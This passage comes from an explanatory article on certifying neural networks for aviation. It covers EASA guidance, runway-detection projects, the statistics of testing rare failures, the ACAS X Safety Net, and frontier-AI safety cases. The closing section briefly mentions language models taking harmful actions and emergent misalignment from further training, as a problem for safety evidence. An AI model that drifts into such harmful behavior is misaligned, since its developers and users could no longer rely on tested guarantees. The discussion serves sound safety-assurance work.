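7. Check that the converted network is still accurate and that it runs within the available time and memory.
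8. Check independently that the engineers used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

Conventional tests against the original requirements come last. Steps 6 and 7 matter because the aircraft's computer usually differs from the one used for training, and converting the network to run on it can change some answers, for example by rounding the weights. A guarantee about the original network doesn't automatically cover the converted one.

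### What stands in for a generalization bound

Christensen and colleagues report that EASA, in its guidance, asks applicants for quantifiable generalization bounds. The bounds theorists have computed for large image classifiers are far too loose for this purpose. For example, the compression bound for ImageNet guaranteed only that the error rate was at most 93.5%.

The two projects relied on a combination of other evidence, mainly the held-out test in step 5. The test result applies only to inputs from the same source as the test set, so engineers have to define that source. They do this by writing down an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network has to work. For a landing system, it might specify daylight, paved runways and a minimum visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues,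 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance.

During flight, a monitor checks whether the inputs still resemble those used in development. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* gives the example of a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Catching such a mistake is hard because the monitor has no correct answer to compare against. It can only check whether the image looks unusual, and it must also be tested for errors.

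Other software can also compare the network's successive answers. If the runway appears to jump 100 meters sideways between two images, at least one answer is wrong. But this check cannot detect an error that stays the same from image to image.

In a later project with the US Federal Aviation Administration, Daedalean's landing system detected a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 kilometers away, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one success in one trial shows only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate on new runways is below 95%.

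### The rule of three

The same calculation shows how much testing a safety-critical system would need. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten thousand test images without a mistake give an upper limit of 0.03%, which would be excellent for most classifiers.

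Under guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 34 years, and a single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Counting images instead of hours doesn't solve this problem. A camera that takes 30 images per second collects three billion in a little over three years, but successive images are nearly identical, so they aren't independent trials. Choosing among networks by their test results also weakens the guarantee, and Cima and colleagues warn that engineers must control this carefully. If engineers run the same test on 100 networks and keep one that made no mistakes, the limit is 7.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

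Tighter generalization bounds would not remove the problem. For a network that makes no mistakes on *n* training examples and has a description of *C* bits, the compression argument limits the true error to

$$\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, a description of 5,000 bits would require about 3.5 trillion examples to guarantee an error rate of at most one in a billion. If *C* were zero, the formula would reduce to the rule of three and still require three billion examples. Any bound that assumes nothing about the task except that the examples are random draws requires at least that many.

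Ordinary software isn't tested for three billion hours either. Regulators accept it because of the evidence from its design, so losing the link between requirements and code is a serious problem.

Engineers can try to split the reliability requirement between the network and a monitor that detects its failures. If the network fails at most once in a million hours and the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those failures, undetected failures occur at most once in a billion hours. Testing the network would take three million hours, and testing the monitor would require 3,000 network failures. But a network that fails once in a million hours would take three billion hours to produce that many. The engineers would therefore have to create artificial failures and assume that the monitor detects real ones equally well.

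A second network may not be a reliable backup, because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, as the 100 copies of the language classifier did.

### Checking every case

For some tasks, engineers can avoid statistics by checking every input. Christensen and colleagues do this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers of ACAS X calculated in advance how good each possible instruction would be in each situation. The results take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store an approximation of them in far less space.

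The simplified horizontal version is a classifier with five classes. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous instruction. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or a recommended weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Because the original table contains the right answer for every entry, engineers can run the network on all of them and store the right answers for the entries it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net. In their best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal instructions and more than ten times smaller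 for vertical ones.

The network in a Safety Net has to memorize as much of the table as it can in little space, but it doesn't need to generalize to new table entries. Real flights also produce inputs that fall between the table's grid points, and checking every entry doesn't prove what the network does there. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover whole regions of the input space, but only with fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach. The full ACAS X specifications are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified tables.

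This method doesn't work for a runway detector, because nobody has a table of the right answers for all possible images. Even at 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels of gray, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible images. No formula defines which images show a runway either, so a formal proof has no complete specification to start from.

### EASA's proposed rules

After the first project with Daedalean, EASA developed its guidance in a series of concept papers, which gradually covered more independent systems.

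| Level | Role of the AI system | Concept paper | Proposed rules of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyze it or decide | First issue, revised in March 2024 | Covered |
| 2 | Cooperates with people, deciding or acting under their oversight | Second issue, March 2024 | Covered |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Proposed third issue, June 2026 | Not covered |

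Possible uses include assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance. EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 on the proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI. The 2025 proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

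The proposed rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The concept papers call for more evidence of generalization than a good average score. Christensen and colleagues list quantifiable bounds, tests against a formal specification, and evidence that the network behaves stably across its entire operating domain, including rare combinations of conditions. EASA suggests that authorities ask how applicants selected their data, how they verified generalization and robustness, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment. It wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. For example, a tool may not need separate approval if people independently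 verify everything it produces. But EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

Applicants can answer most of these questions with measurements, but they have to guess how the network will behave in conditions they didn't sample. A usable theory of learning could predict which features a network will rely on, given its architecture and training data. If it predicted that a network would recognize runways partly by the grass beside them, engineers would know to collect images from deserts. It could also save work after an update. Retraining can change a network's behavior without changing its test score, so applicants currently have to collect much of the evidence again.

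### Safety cases for frontier models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and researchers have written one for a Safety Net, with a diagram connecting each claim to its evidence. Developers of the most advanced AI models are now adopting the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies it to training, when the model is still changing.

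The kind of evidence aviation uses is harder to get for a general-purpose language model. A landing system has fixed weights and a limited operating domain, whereas a language model can receive almost any request. To show by testing that the model takes some harmful action in fewer than one in a million tasks, developers would need three million independent tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones the model will be given in practice. The result would apply only to the version tested, and further training could change the model's behavior in unexpected ways, as emergent misalignment shows.

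Theory would therefore be most useful here if it could put a bound on how much a given amount of training can change a model's behavior. Test results from one version could then count as evidence about the next. The neural tangent kernel does something similar for lazily trained networks, so developers might be able to use it in a safety case if fine-tuning stays close to lazy training. But the predictions of emergent misalignment described earlier required results from networks that were already fine-tuned.
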